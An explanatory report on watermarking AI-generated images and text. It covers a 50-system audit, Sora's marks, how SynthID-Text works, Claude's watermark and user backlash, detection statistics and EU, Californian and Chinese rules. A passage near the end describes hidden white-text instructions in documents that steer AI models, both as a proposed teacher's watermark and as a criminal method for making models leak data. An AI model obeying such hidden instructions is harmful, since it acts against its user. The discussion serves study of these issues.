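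## Marks in AI-generated images, from the model developer to the app

Meta controls its smart glasses even after selling them, but AI-generated pictures rarely have one company in charge. One firm may train the model, another may build an app on it, and a social network then shows the picture to people who have never heard of either firm. The mark can get lost at any of these steps, sometimes by accident.

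### Logos, metadata and pixels

*AI Watermarking* (2026) notes that Meta puts a visible logo on the photorealistic images it generates and that Snapchat adds a small ghost icon. The provider can stop adding such a mark at any time, and a user can crop it out or paint over it.

Metadata is text stored in the image file alongside the pixels. The simplest kind puts the generator's name in a "creator" field, which anyone can edit. The signature on a content credential exposes such edits, but users can still delete the whole record or lose it by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) mentions uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots as possible causes. Social networks often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

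A pixel watermark slightly alters the picture in a pattern that a detector can recognize. It can survive a screenshot, which makes it harder for a user to remove. Google applies its SynthID watermark to all the images its AI generates, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). But software has to add the pattern, and a business that runs a model on its own computers can usually skip that step.

Some providers also keep a fingerprint, a short code computed from the image, in a database. YouTube finds copyrighted material in much the same way. A user can't delete a fingerprint, because the file doesn't contain it, but only someone with access to the database can look for a match.

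### An audit of 50 image generators

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) provides the best evidence on how often these marks reach the finished picture. In it, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 popular image generators and grouped them by who made the underlying model.

Ten of the systems were run by the model's own developer, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers found these by searching Google for "AI image generation" and kept only those that people in Europe could try for free. They found another 30 through the same search in Google and in Apple's App Store. Half of these openly used another firm's model, typically through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The other half sold the service under their own brand without naming the model. The last ten came from Hugging Face, a platform where developers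 share models. They were the five most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the page, and five trending apps.

The researchers generated at least two images with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system refused, of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They wanted to see whether any system labeled deepfakes specifically, but none did, and those that used a visible label put it on every image.

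To find hidden marks, the researchers read each system's documentation and any available code, extracted the metadata and ran C2PA's checking tool. They also ran Google's watermark detector and one from an open-source watermarking library that two model developers, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, had used.

| Who offers the generator | Systems | Machine-readable mark at least sometimes | Machine-readable mark consistently | Visible mark | Visible mark that users can remove |
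|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A business using another firm's model | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A page or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A business that does not name the model | 15 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 5 |

The gap between the developers and everyone else is probably not due to chance. If the 19 systems with machine-readable marks had been distributed at random among the 50, the ten developers would have had eight or more of them only about 0.4% of the time. The differences between the other three groups are small enough to be due to chance. Consistent marks were present in 80% of the developers' systems, compared with 15% of the rest.

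Even the model developers mostly used weak marks. Of the eight, only Google and Stability AI used a pixel watermark. The other six relied on metadata, three of them without C2PA's signature.

The audit may have missed some marks, since a provider could use a technique it never disclosed. Some systems also had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have destroyed its metadata. But the audit counted a system as marked based on the provider's documentation alone. This probably favors large companies, which tend to document more.

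### Why so many apps had no mark

Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that when developers mark images in their own apps, images from other businesses that use the same models aren't automatically marked. The audit examined only finished images, some of which may never have had a mark, so it can't show that app makers remove marks because their customers dislike them.

The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. OpenAI had said that images from its DALL·E 3 model would carry C2PA metadata both through the API and in ChatGPT, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). The audit found no machine-readable mark in images from DaVinci, an app that used both DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. If the test images came from DALL·E, the metadata was lost on the way, though the app could have removed it by accident just by resizing them. But the images may have come from Stable Diffusion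 instead.

Cost probably explains why some images lack pixel watermarks, since a small business might have to add and maintain the watermarking itself. It doesn't explain missing metadata well, because writing a line of text into a file costs almost nothing.

Some providers also seem not to have known that their images were watermarked. In six systems outside the developers' group, the open-source library's detector found a pixel watermark that the providers never mentioned. In five of the six, it appeared on only some of the images. This looks like a default setting that nobody had changed. Leonardo.Ai appears in the audit twice, once with its own model and once with models from Black Forest Labs. The researchers found no mark on images from its own model, but they found watermarks on some images from the Black Forest Labs models.

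A company's size may matter more than whether it develops the model or the app. Microsoft's Bing and the design company Canva both marked their images although they used other firms' models. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies may want to keep unmarked AI images out of their own social networks and training data, a reason that doesn't apply to small app makers.

Given these facts, app operators seem indifferent to marks rather than hostile to them. Customers don't notice an invisible mark, so an operator gains little by removing one and nothing by adding one. If so, most operators will pass on images with whatever marks the developer included. A researcher could test this by comparing the marks in images requested directly from a developer's API with those in similar images requested through apps that use it.

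The audit predates the EU's legal duty to mark AI output, which took effect in August 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the count since. The closest later study is Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published that same month. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organization WITNESS examined 13 large providers. Seven appeared to have no public tool for checking whether content came from their systems. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognized every test image from its own company's generator. A tool could have failed because the image had no mark or because the tool missed it. The study also provides little evidence about small apps, which had the fewest marks in 2025.

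Developers have meanwhile begun to add marks earlier in the process. Since May 2026, OpenAI has put SynthID into images generated through its API as well as those from ChatGPT. An app maker therefore receives a picture that already has a pixel watermark and would have to work to remove it. In October, Chawake (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* that Apple had also adopted SynthID for pictures from its Image Playground app and some AI-edited photos. If operators are mostly indifferent to marks, a new audit should find many more of them in apps built on OpenAI's models.

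For most viewers, a mark is useful only if the social network reads it and adds a label. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labeled 169 of them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test, in early 2026, with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, with 67% labeled, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105. Meta, which owns Instagram and sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding content credentials to images from its own generator.

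### Stable Diffusion's optional watermark

Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is an open-weight image model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Its developer's code generated a picture, then added an invisible watermark in a separate step. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues point out in *The Stable Signature* that a user could disable that step by changing a single line of the code. Programmers who wrote their own software for the model could leave it out.

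InvokeAI, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, made the watermark optional and left it off by default. If the user turned it on, the software hid the word "InvokeAI" in each picture. InvokeAI's guide, *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, encouraged people to turn it on before sharing pictures online, because unmarked AI images could contaminate the training data of future models. It also warned that the watermark made files somewhat larger and that some users thought it reduced image quality. Few users were likely to accept even small drawbacks to protect other people's training data.

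The 2025 audit suggests that such omissions were common. Three of the Hugging Face pages the researchers tested ran versions of Stable Diffusion, and they found no mark on the images from any of the three.

### Building the mark into the model

Fernandez and colleagues proposed building the watermark into the image model itself, so that there is no separate line of watermarking code to delete. Models like Stable Diffusion first compose a picture in a compressed form, which a part called the decoder then turns into pixels. The researchers altered the decoder's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that every picture it produces contains the watermark.

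The method has two stages. The researchers first train one network to hide a message in pictures and another, the extractor, to read it back even after someone has cropped or compressed them. They then discard the first network and choose a fixed signature of 48 bits, each either 0 or 1. The second stage retrains the decoder to minimize

L = L_m + λL_i

where L_m measures how far the extractor's reading is from the signature, L_i measures how much the picture differs from what the original decoder would have made, and λ sets the balance between them. This takes about a minute on a single graphics processor and fewer than 500 images.

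To check a picture, the extractor reads 48 bits from it and counts how many match the signature. An unmarked picture should match about 24 by chance. If the test requires at least 41 matches, about three in ten million unmarked pictures will pass.

With a stricter threshold, which would wrongly flag only one unmarked picture in a billion, the test detected 99% of unaltered pictures from the model. It detected 84% after the researchers cropped away nine-tenths of each picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. A developer could also give each customer a copy of the model with a different signature. The researchers estimate that the test would identify the right customer out of 100,000 from a single unaltered picture 98% of the time, and 40% of the time after the combined edits.

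Later work weakened the case for relying on such marks, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker with full access to the model. But most app makers are probably not dedicated attackers. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that if the few model developers behind most image apps built in robust watermarks, a business would have to deliberately remove the mark, whereas now it has to add one. That would help with indifferent operators, even if others still removed the mark.

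### Selling the right to remove the logo

Visible logos, by contrast, were almost equally common in both groups. Two of the ten developers' systems had one, as did seven of the other 40. Five of those seven let the user remove it, two through a setting and three through a paid plan. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that several smaller companies use the logo to persuade people to subscribe. Google likewise exempted its AI Ultra subscribers before it let everyone turn the logo off.

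A company that charges users to remove its logo has a good reason to put the logo on free images. But the logo then protects the public only from users who won't pay, and a subscription fee will hardly deter a fraudster who hopes to steal thousands of dollars.

Many paying customers have an innocent reason to dislike the logo. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *SORA : Why Watermarks Devalue AI Products and Should Be Removed*, a user complains that the logo makes people feel they have paid for a "crippled" product, and recommends invisible watermarks instead. These would satisfy a designer who only wants a clean picture, and platforms could still detect them, but a viewer without a detector would see no mark.

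### What happened to Sora's marks

The first version of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, had visible watermarks "by default" and C2PA metadata on every video, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024). When Sora 2 came out on September 30, 2025, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) said that all videos would have both a visible watermark and the metadata at launch. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora.

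Sora 2's watermark was a small cloud with cartoon eyes. Within days, about half a dozen websites offered to remove it. 404 Media tried three of them for its article *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the watermark in seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable, because similar services had appeared within hours of earlier releases. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, had also seen tools that defeated the metadata. She pointed to an AI-generated video of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway, one copy of which had no watermark and almost 5 million likes on TikTok.

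OpenAI itself soon began leaving the logo off some videos. According to Roboin Blog (2025), subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan found around October 11 that the logo no longer appeared on videos they generated from text or on their older videos. OpenAI had not announced the change. Users without the plan could download only videos with the logo.

*OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* describes one user's small test of the web version on one computer. Pro downloads without the logo had a C2PA metadata record, but downloads with the logo had none, although OpenAI had said that every video would have one. If the test was representative, anyone who used a logo-removal site on an ordinary download got a video with neither mark. A Pro subscriber's logo-free download would have been easier to trace, at least until the subscriber deleted the metadata.

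By March 2026 OpenAI had weakened its promise of visible watermarks. The launch statement said that all outputs had one, but *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that "many outputs" do. The same page still says that every video has both visible and invisible signals. OpenAI kept a firmer rule for videos made from photos of real people, which would always have a watermark when shared. This is sensible because those videos could do particular harm to the people in them.

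The day after that page appeared, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close Sora to save computing power and narrow its focus. The marks seem to have had nothing to do with the decision. The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on September 24. OpenAI has since considered bringing Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

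Sora videos that people had already downloaded can still circulate. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will permanently delete the data from each person's use of Sora once any final export period ends. If that includes the records behind its internal search tools, OpenAI will no longer be able to trace a Sora video that has lost its other marks.

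## The watermark in Claude's text, and the one OpenAI did not release

Text is harder to watermark than images because a page has only a few hundred words, all visible to the reader, while an image has millions of pixels in which software can hide a mark. OpenAI nevertheless had working prototypes of a text watermark for ChatGPT about two years before the Wall Street Journal reported on them in August 2024, though it had chosen not to release the watermark. According to internal documents cited by the Journal, the method was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough of the text.

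Surveys from April 2023 help explain OpenAI's choice not to release its watermark. *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the Journal's account of them. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, 69% thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

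The watermark would have benefited the general public, while ChatGPT's users would have had to put up with it. The possible loss to ChatGPT was large even if no one left entirely. If the users who would use it less were as active as everyone else and each halved their use, ChatGPT would lose about 15% of its traffic. Willison thought the public would gain little because determined cheats would switch to another tool.

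OpenAI began to mark text only after EU law required it. In August 2026, it still described marking text as a goal. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, describes a phased approach that gives researchers access to the detector first. The watermark, textGrain, goes into eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and API customers anywhere can opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). OpenAI's tests show that editing can weaken the watermark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

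ChatGPT users outside the EU therefore still get unmarked text, as do businesses that use the API and take no steps to have it marked. The audit of image generators suggests that many businesses will take no such steps.

### How SynthID-Text chooses words

Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024 and had already applied to Google's Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. OpenAI never adopted Aaronson's own version, according to Liu and colleagues.

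A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it calculates how likely every possible token is, and then software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark changes only how the software makes the draw. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the procedure:

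1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a seed. The seed looks random, but anyone who has the key and the text can calculate it again.
2. The seed gives every possible token a score of 0 or 1. The scores have nothing to do with meaning, and a new seed produces new scores.
3. The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The token with the higher score wins each pair, and chance settles the ties.
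4. The winners meet in further rounds, each with its own set of scores, until one token is left. The model writes that token and moves on to the next position.

The researchers generally used 30 rounds. Running them directly would require about a billion candidates for every token, so the researchers also give a more efficient calculation.

A single round shows the effect. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose each has a probability of 50%, and the key gives "overcast" a score of 1 and "grey" a score of 0. The software draws two candidates. Half the time they differ, and "overcast" wins. A quarter of the time both are "overcast", and a quarter of the time both are "grey", so "overcast" appears 75% of the time in this position. If the preceding four words were different, the scores might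 be reversed. Averaged over all possible seeds, each word still appears half the time, so a reader without the key has no pattern to notice.

The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model has. Let C be the chance that the two candidates differ. If they are the same token, the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates have a 0, so it scores 1 three-quarters of the time. The expected score of the chosen token is therefore

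1/2 + C/4

In the weather example, C is 1/2 and the expected score is 0.625. When the model gives one next word all of the probability, C is zero and there is no mark. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Much computer code is similar, because a different term would break the program.

Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to spread probability over fewer possible next words, so the same method may leave a weaker watermark as models improve. A provider could compensate with a stronger version, in which more than two candidates compete in each match, but this lowers the quality of the text, which gives a company worried about losing customers a reason to avoid it.

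### How much text a detector needs

The detector uses the key to recalculate the scores for each word in a text, then averages them. It doesn't need the model. Unmarked text should average about 0.50, because its writer chose the words without regard to the scores.

As a simplified example, suppose each word has a single yes-or-no score and that marked text averages 0.55, which the formula above gives when C is 20%. One such score has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over n words has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The gap between marked and unmarked text, counted in standard deviations, is

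(0.55 − 0.50) / (0.5/√n) = 0.1√n

This is 1 standard deviation at 100 words and 4 at 1,600 words. The table shows what that means for a detector that wrongly flags one unmarked text in a thousand.

| Length in words | Signal in standard deviations | Share of marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2% |
| 400 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 82% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 97% |

Real detectors need less text than this because each token has about 30 scores, although the later rounds add less evidence than the first ones. But the watermark is still hard to detect in short texts and in texts that a person and a model wrote together. If half the words in the example are the person's, the average falls to 0.525. The signal is then half as strong, so the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same confidence.

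Detections are also less reliable when marked text is rare. In the example from Phan and colleagues, it is so rare that more than half of the detections are false. A teacher may be able to trust detections much more. If half of 1,000 essays have the mark, the same detector, which finds 90% of marked texts, catches 450 of them and wrongly flags about one essay or none. OpenAI's figure of 99.9% doesn't show how reliable a detection is, because a detector with a high detection rate can raise many false alarms or very few.

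Phan and colleagues add that false alarms increase with the number of keys. Each provider has its own key, so someone who wants to know whether any AI wrote a text has to run several tests. With ten independent keys, each with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, about 1% of unmarked documents would fail at least one test. Across the million documents in the example, false detections would rise from 999 to nearly 10,000, and only about 8% of all detections would be correct.

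### What Anthropic did

Anthropic disclosed its watermark in August 2026 by updating a help page. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg takes this as a sign that Anthropic saw the watermark as compliance rather than a new feature. The text carries no visible label, and users cannot turn the watermark off.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the company applies the mark at the level of the model. The mark therefore appears in text from the Claude apps, the coding tool Claude Code and the API, and when a business uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Models released since August 2 have had it from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. It now covers 19 models, though on six of the older ones it can be unreliable if a developer changes certain default settings.

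Anthropic's design closes most of the gap the image audit found. A small business that builds an app on Claude doesn't have to add the mark, maintain it or even know about it. Compared with OpenAI's opt-in for API customers, this design should put marks in far more of the text that reaches the public through other companies' products.

Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide. In August it said this was because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region, and that it would keep looking at other approaches. OpenAI has since limited its own mark to the EU. If Anthropic finds a way to do the same that it trusts, readers outside the EU could lose this protection, which no law guarantees them.

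The mark contains nothing about the user, the user's organization or the conversation, so detecting it can't expose an anonymous author. That removes one reason to strip it. Susser and colleagues point out that marks identifying individual users are much less realistic in text than in video, because text has too little room for them.

Few people can check for the mark, and someone who receives a suspicious letter can't test it. Anthropic offers detection in a private preview to organizations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that have to check their own output.

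Liu and colleagues describe a dilemma over who should have access to a watermark detector. If anyone can use it, people can probe it to learn how to remove or forge the mark. If only chosen institutions can use it, someone has to manage access, and those left out may reasonably call it unfair. Restricted access also makes it harder for people who try to remove the mark to find out whether they succeeded. But for now it also means that most people who might want to know where a text came from can't check for the mark.

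### What users objected to

Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) called it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about where the text came from.

The available evidence suggests that the watermark reduces quality very little or not at all. Google added it to some of Gemini's live answers and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Averages can't rule out that some sentences got worse, but the software would have picked among the same words at random anyway, so the watermark didn't replace carefully chosen words. Dathathri and colleagues do report that answers to the same prompt become somewhat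 less varied.

Other users feared what people would conclude from the mark. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, describes Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and paid for Claude's Max plan, which starts at $100 a month. Villarroya worried that the mark would remain in his own writing after Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling or corrected its citations, and that the mark could cause trouble in places with strict rules on AI. Others didn't want a lasting trace of AI in work for clients. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same problem for press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate a press release.

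Anthropic answers that the mark attaches only to words that Claude chooses. Proofreading changes few words, often too few for a detector to register, which should reassure people who use Claude to check their spelling. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the result has a full-strength mark even if every idea in it is the author's.

The 69% of ChatGPT users who expected false accusations in 2023 may have been thinking of faulty detectors. With a watermark, people could more often be wronged because somebody misreads a correct detection. A mark shows that Claude probably processed the text at some point, but it can't distinguish a student who had Claude write an essay from one who wrote it in Spanish and had Claude translate it. Liu and colleagues note that this particularly penalizes non-native speakers. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards,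 2026) reports that fiction writers have also said a mark could wreck their reputations. Edwards, an internet law specialist, has limited sympathy for them. She thinks Anthropic has been candid about what the mark means, and that anyone whose reputation it would destroy should avoid using Claude even for part of the work.

### Whether users left

From August 10, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions and gave the watermark as a reason. Business Insider interviewed four of them, including Villarroya, who was moving to Cursor and Grok. Loupia's *Claude se met à marquer les textes de ses utilisateurs* (2026) reports that several Max subscribers had left and called the mark intrusive. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) described "a noticeable wave" of cancellations.

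Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. Both accounts could be true, because the company had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, besides its individual subscribers, and a few dozen departures would be hard to notice among the ordinary ones. Some of those who left may also never have received a marked text, since on August 14 Anthropic's explanation still described the watermark as a feature of future models.

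Revenue figures don't show an effect either. *退訂潮？* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reports that an outside tracker put Claude Code's annualized revenue at about $15.12 billion on August 10, and that its growth had slowed from over 600% to 5.2%. Revenue was still growing, and the figures stop on the day the posts about cancellations began. Users were also unhappy about new usage limits, and OpenAI's Codex was catching up, so the slowdown could have had other causes.

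The situation in August 2026 was close to the one OpenAI had asked about in 2023. Claude had a text watermark, or was about to get one, and ChatGPT did not. If nearly 30% of Claude's users had sharply reduced their use, Anthropic would probably have noticed. Its denial is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic was an interested party, responded within days of the announcement, and addressed cancellations but not usage. That leaves out subscribers who kept their plan but moved half of their work to ChatGPT. Still, the reported reaction was tiny compared with the stated intentions. Google had marked Gemini's text by 2024, and Edwards finds it strange that this caused no similar backlash.

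Several things could explain the gap. People often say they will leave a service and then stay. Many of Claude's users write code, which has few marks, while ChatGPT's users in 2023 included many students with reason to fear a detector. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed the same EU code, so users may also have expected the other big providers to follow.

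Access to the detector may matter most, because a mark that hardly anyone can read does the user little harm. If Anthropic opened detection to every employer and client, the mark would protect more people, but more users would have a reason to stop using Claude or remove the mark. Users' calm reaction in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how they would react to a public detector.

### The removal tools

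Developers released tools to remove Claude's watermark within days. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of them had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by August 19. A star works like a bookmark, and many people star a project out of curiosity or to support a cause. The stars show that programmers were interested, but they don't measure how often the watermark is removed, because one company could run all its text through such a tool while thousands of people who starred it might never use it.

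Guillaume Meyer, who made one of the tools, said his purpose was not to help anyone commit fraud or break the law. He objected to the way Claude marks text and preferred signed metadata like that of C2PA. Metadata would be more transparent in one respect, because it can record what the software did. But it would also be easier to lose than the mark Meyer set out to remove, because it disappears when someone copies the text into an email, and people share much AI text that way.

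Edwards expects ordinary people to accept automatic marks, the unscrupulous to evade them, and people with strong views on free speech to remove them or find a service without them. She compares this with the failure of laws that required senders to label spam. But she thinks the watermark will probably survive in everyday consumer and commercial use, because most people don't bother with removal tools. If she is right on both points, the watermark could inform readers about ordinary AI text but would be poorly suited to catching fraud.

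### Marks that benefit whoever pays for them

Liu and colleagues argue that text watermarks will spread where the party that bears the burden also benefits. In the version they published in July 2026, they dropped weak resistance to removal from their list of main barriers but kept competition, control of the detector and the problem of crediting human work.

One of their examples is a provider that marks its own text so that it can filter that text out of future training data, because models can deteriorate if they train on too much AI output. The provider needs no public detector, and users have little reason to care. If users rewrite the text until the mark disappears, the result may even be better training material. This motive might help explain why Google marked Gemini's text before any law required it, although Dathathri and colleagues present the watermark as a way to identify AI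 text and limit misuse.

Their main proposal is to let the person who wants the mark add it. A teacher hides an instruction in an assignment, for example in white text on a white page, telling any AI model to favor words that begin with certain letters. A student who uploads the file gets an essay with that pattern, and the teacher counts first letters. Suppose those letters normally begin half of all words, and the instruction raises this to 65%. By the same arithmetic as before, the signal is 0.3√n standard deviations, which reaches 3 in an essay of 100 words. The organizers of a scientific conference could use the same method on reviewers who are not supposed to use AI.

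Here the teacher does the work and gets the benefit, and the provider doesn't have to mark everyone's text and lose customers as a result. Liu and colleagues compare this with the pattern that central banks print on banknotes so that photocopiers will detect it and not copy the notes. They cite experiments in which such marks worked well on leading models of the time.

Providers' and teachers' interests may not align as closely as Liu and colleagues suggest when they say that the provider only has to make its models better at following instructions. Criminals also hide instructions in documents, to make AI models leak data or act against the user, so providers have a strong reason to train models to ignore hidden text. A model that resists those attacks would probably ignore the teacher's hidden instructions too, unless the provider made an exception that criminals could not copy. The method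 also depends on students not knowing about it.

Events since 2025 support part of the wider argument. Liu and colleagues doubted that regulation alone would bring broad adoption, because rules stop at borders and people can run open models at home. The EU's law got OpenAI to mark ChatGPT's text within months, after the company had held back a working method for years. But OpenAI left the text unmarked outside the EU, where the law didn't require it to do otherwise. Anthropic did mark text beyond the EU, though by its own account only because it couldn't easily avoid it.

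### Counting AI text in bulk

Susser and colleagues propose using text watermarks to estimate how common AI-generated text is across a group, which doesn't require every mark to survive. They compare this to testing wastewater for a virus, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without testing individual residents. A university could estimate how much of its students' work is AI-generated and then change how it sets assignments, without accusing anyone.

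A social network can detect the watermark across many posts even when each post is too short to label. If posts average 100 words, each marked post gives a signal of only 1 standard deviation in the simplified example, which is far too weak to label it. But if 10% of all posts have the mark, the average score across the network is 0.505 instead of 0.500, and the signal over n words is 0.01√n standard deviations. It reaches 4 standard deviations at 160,000 words, or 1,600 posts. If users stripped the mark from half of the marked posts, the network would need 6,400 posts, which is still a small number for a social network.

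The network would then have good evidence that marked text exists, but it would estimate the share at 5% when 10% of the text started with a mark. This error matters less for trends, because if users always strip half the marks, a doubling of the estimate still means that AI text has doubled.

Trends mislead when the marking changes, as with OpenAI's decision of October 2026. A European university that tests for both companies' marks would see a jump in detected AI text once ChatGPT's text began to carry a mark, even if its students had not changed their habits. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a critical mass of providers, but they expect a few large companies to be enough. The EU may soon meet that condition. Elsewhere, a count would include text from Claude and miss most of the text from ChatGPT.

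The calculation also assumes that unmarked text averages exactly 0.500. Many people post the same slogans and stock phrases, and a repeated phrase gets the same scores each time, so the true average for a given key could be slightly different. If it were 0.501, the network would conclude that 2% of its posts were AI-generated when none were. An error of that size hardly matters when the real share is 30%, but it would make the estimate useless when the real share is 1%.

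Susser and colleagues also expect users to leave a mark in place if it serves only to measure totals. The reaction to Claude's watermark shows how hard it is to assure users of this. The mark doesn't identify anyone, and Anthropic didn't propose to punish anybody, but users still objected because they were worried about clients, employers and universities. Their fear was reasonable, because schools and police forces, among others, can apply to use Anthropic's detector, and nothing in the watermark prevents them from testing one person's essay or letter.

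A provider could make the assurance more credible by restricting what the detector reports. For example, a school might have to submit essays in batches of at least 1,000 and receive only an estimate of the share that are watermarked. Teachers could not use that figure to accuse a particular student, so students would have less reason to strip the watermark. But many schools that want a detector want to catch individual students, and this one would not help them do that.

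## Laws that require marks and try to keep them in place

The EU's AI Act led both Anthropic and OpenAI to mark their models' text, but a mark helps the public only if it remains when somebody sees the content. An operator can drop the mark, a user can strip it, often with a tool someone else wrote, and a social network can delete it on upload. Three sets of rules now require marks: Article 50 of the AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, and China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect in September 2025. All three bind providers, but they differ much more in what they require of everyone else.

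| Who could lose or remove the mark | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Must mark images, sound, video and text | Must mark images, sound and video if it has over 1 million monthly users | Must add a hidden mark, and a visible one if the content could mislead people |
| Operator | Has the same duty as a provider | Must keep the system able to add marks, or lose its license | Has the same duties as other AI services |
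| Platform | No duty to keep marks | From 2027, must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Must check for marks and label the content |
| User | Must disclose deepfakes, if using AI professionally | No duty | Must declare AI content when posting it, and not maliciously remove marks |
| Maker of removal tools | No duty | No duty | Must not supply tools for malicious removal |

### What providers have to do

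Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can identify it. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Without the feasibility limit, every company that offers a chatbot might be breaking the law, since anyone can paraphrase a text until its watermark disappears. Edwards thinks removal tools don't put Anthropic in breach as long as it takes state-of-the-art precautions.

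The duty began on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2, which is probably why OpenAI could wait until October to announce its text watermark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and mid-sized ones, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* (2026). A large company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion.

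Words like "robust" are vague, so independent experts drew up the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough. On November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI were not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to them.

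For images, audio, video and formatted documents, the Code generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the metadata requirement. Using both marks helps because different things destroy them. Suppose metadata survives 30% of uploads, a watermark survives 80%, and the two losses are independent. At least one mark then survives 86% of uploads (1 − 0.7 × 0.2). The benefit is smaller against someone who deliberately removes both.

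Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark for it, and exempts very short texts. Texts of just over 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, should still carry a watermark, though the Code allows for less reliable detection at that length. Partly for this reason, providers may limit their text detectors to verified experts for now. Detectors for other content that the public may see must be open to the public.

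Under the Code, marks should also withstand ordinary handling, including compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning. Signatories must also test marks against deliberate attacks, but they choose which attacks are plausible enough to test. All of this again applies only as far as it is technically feasible.

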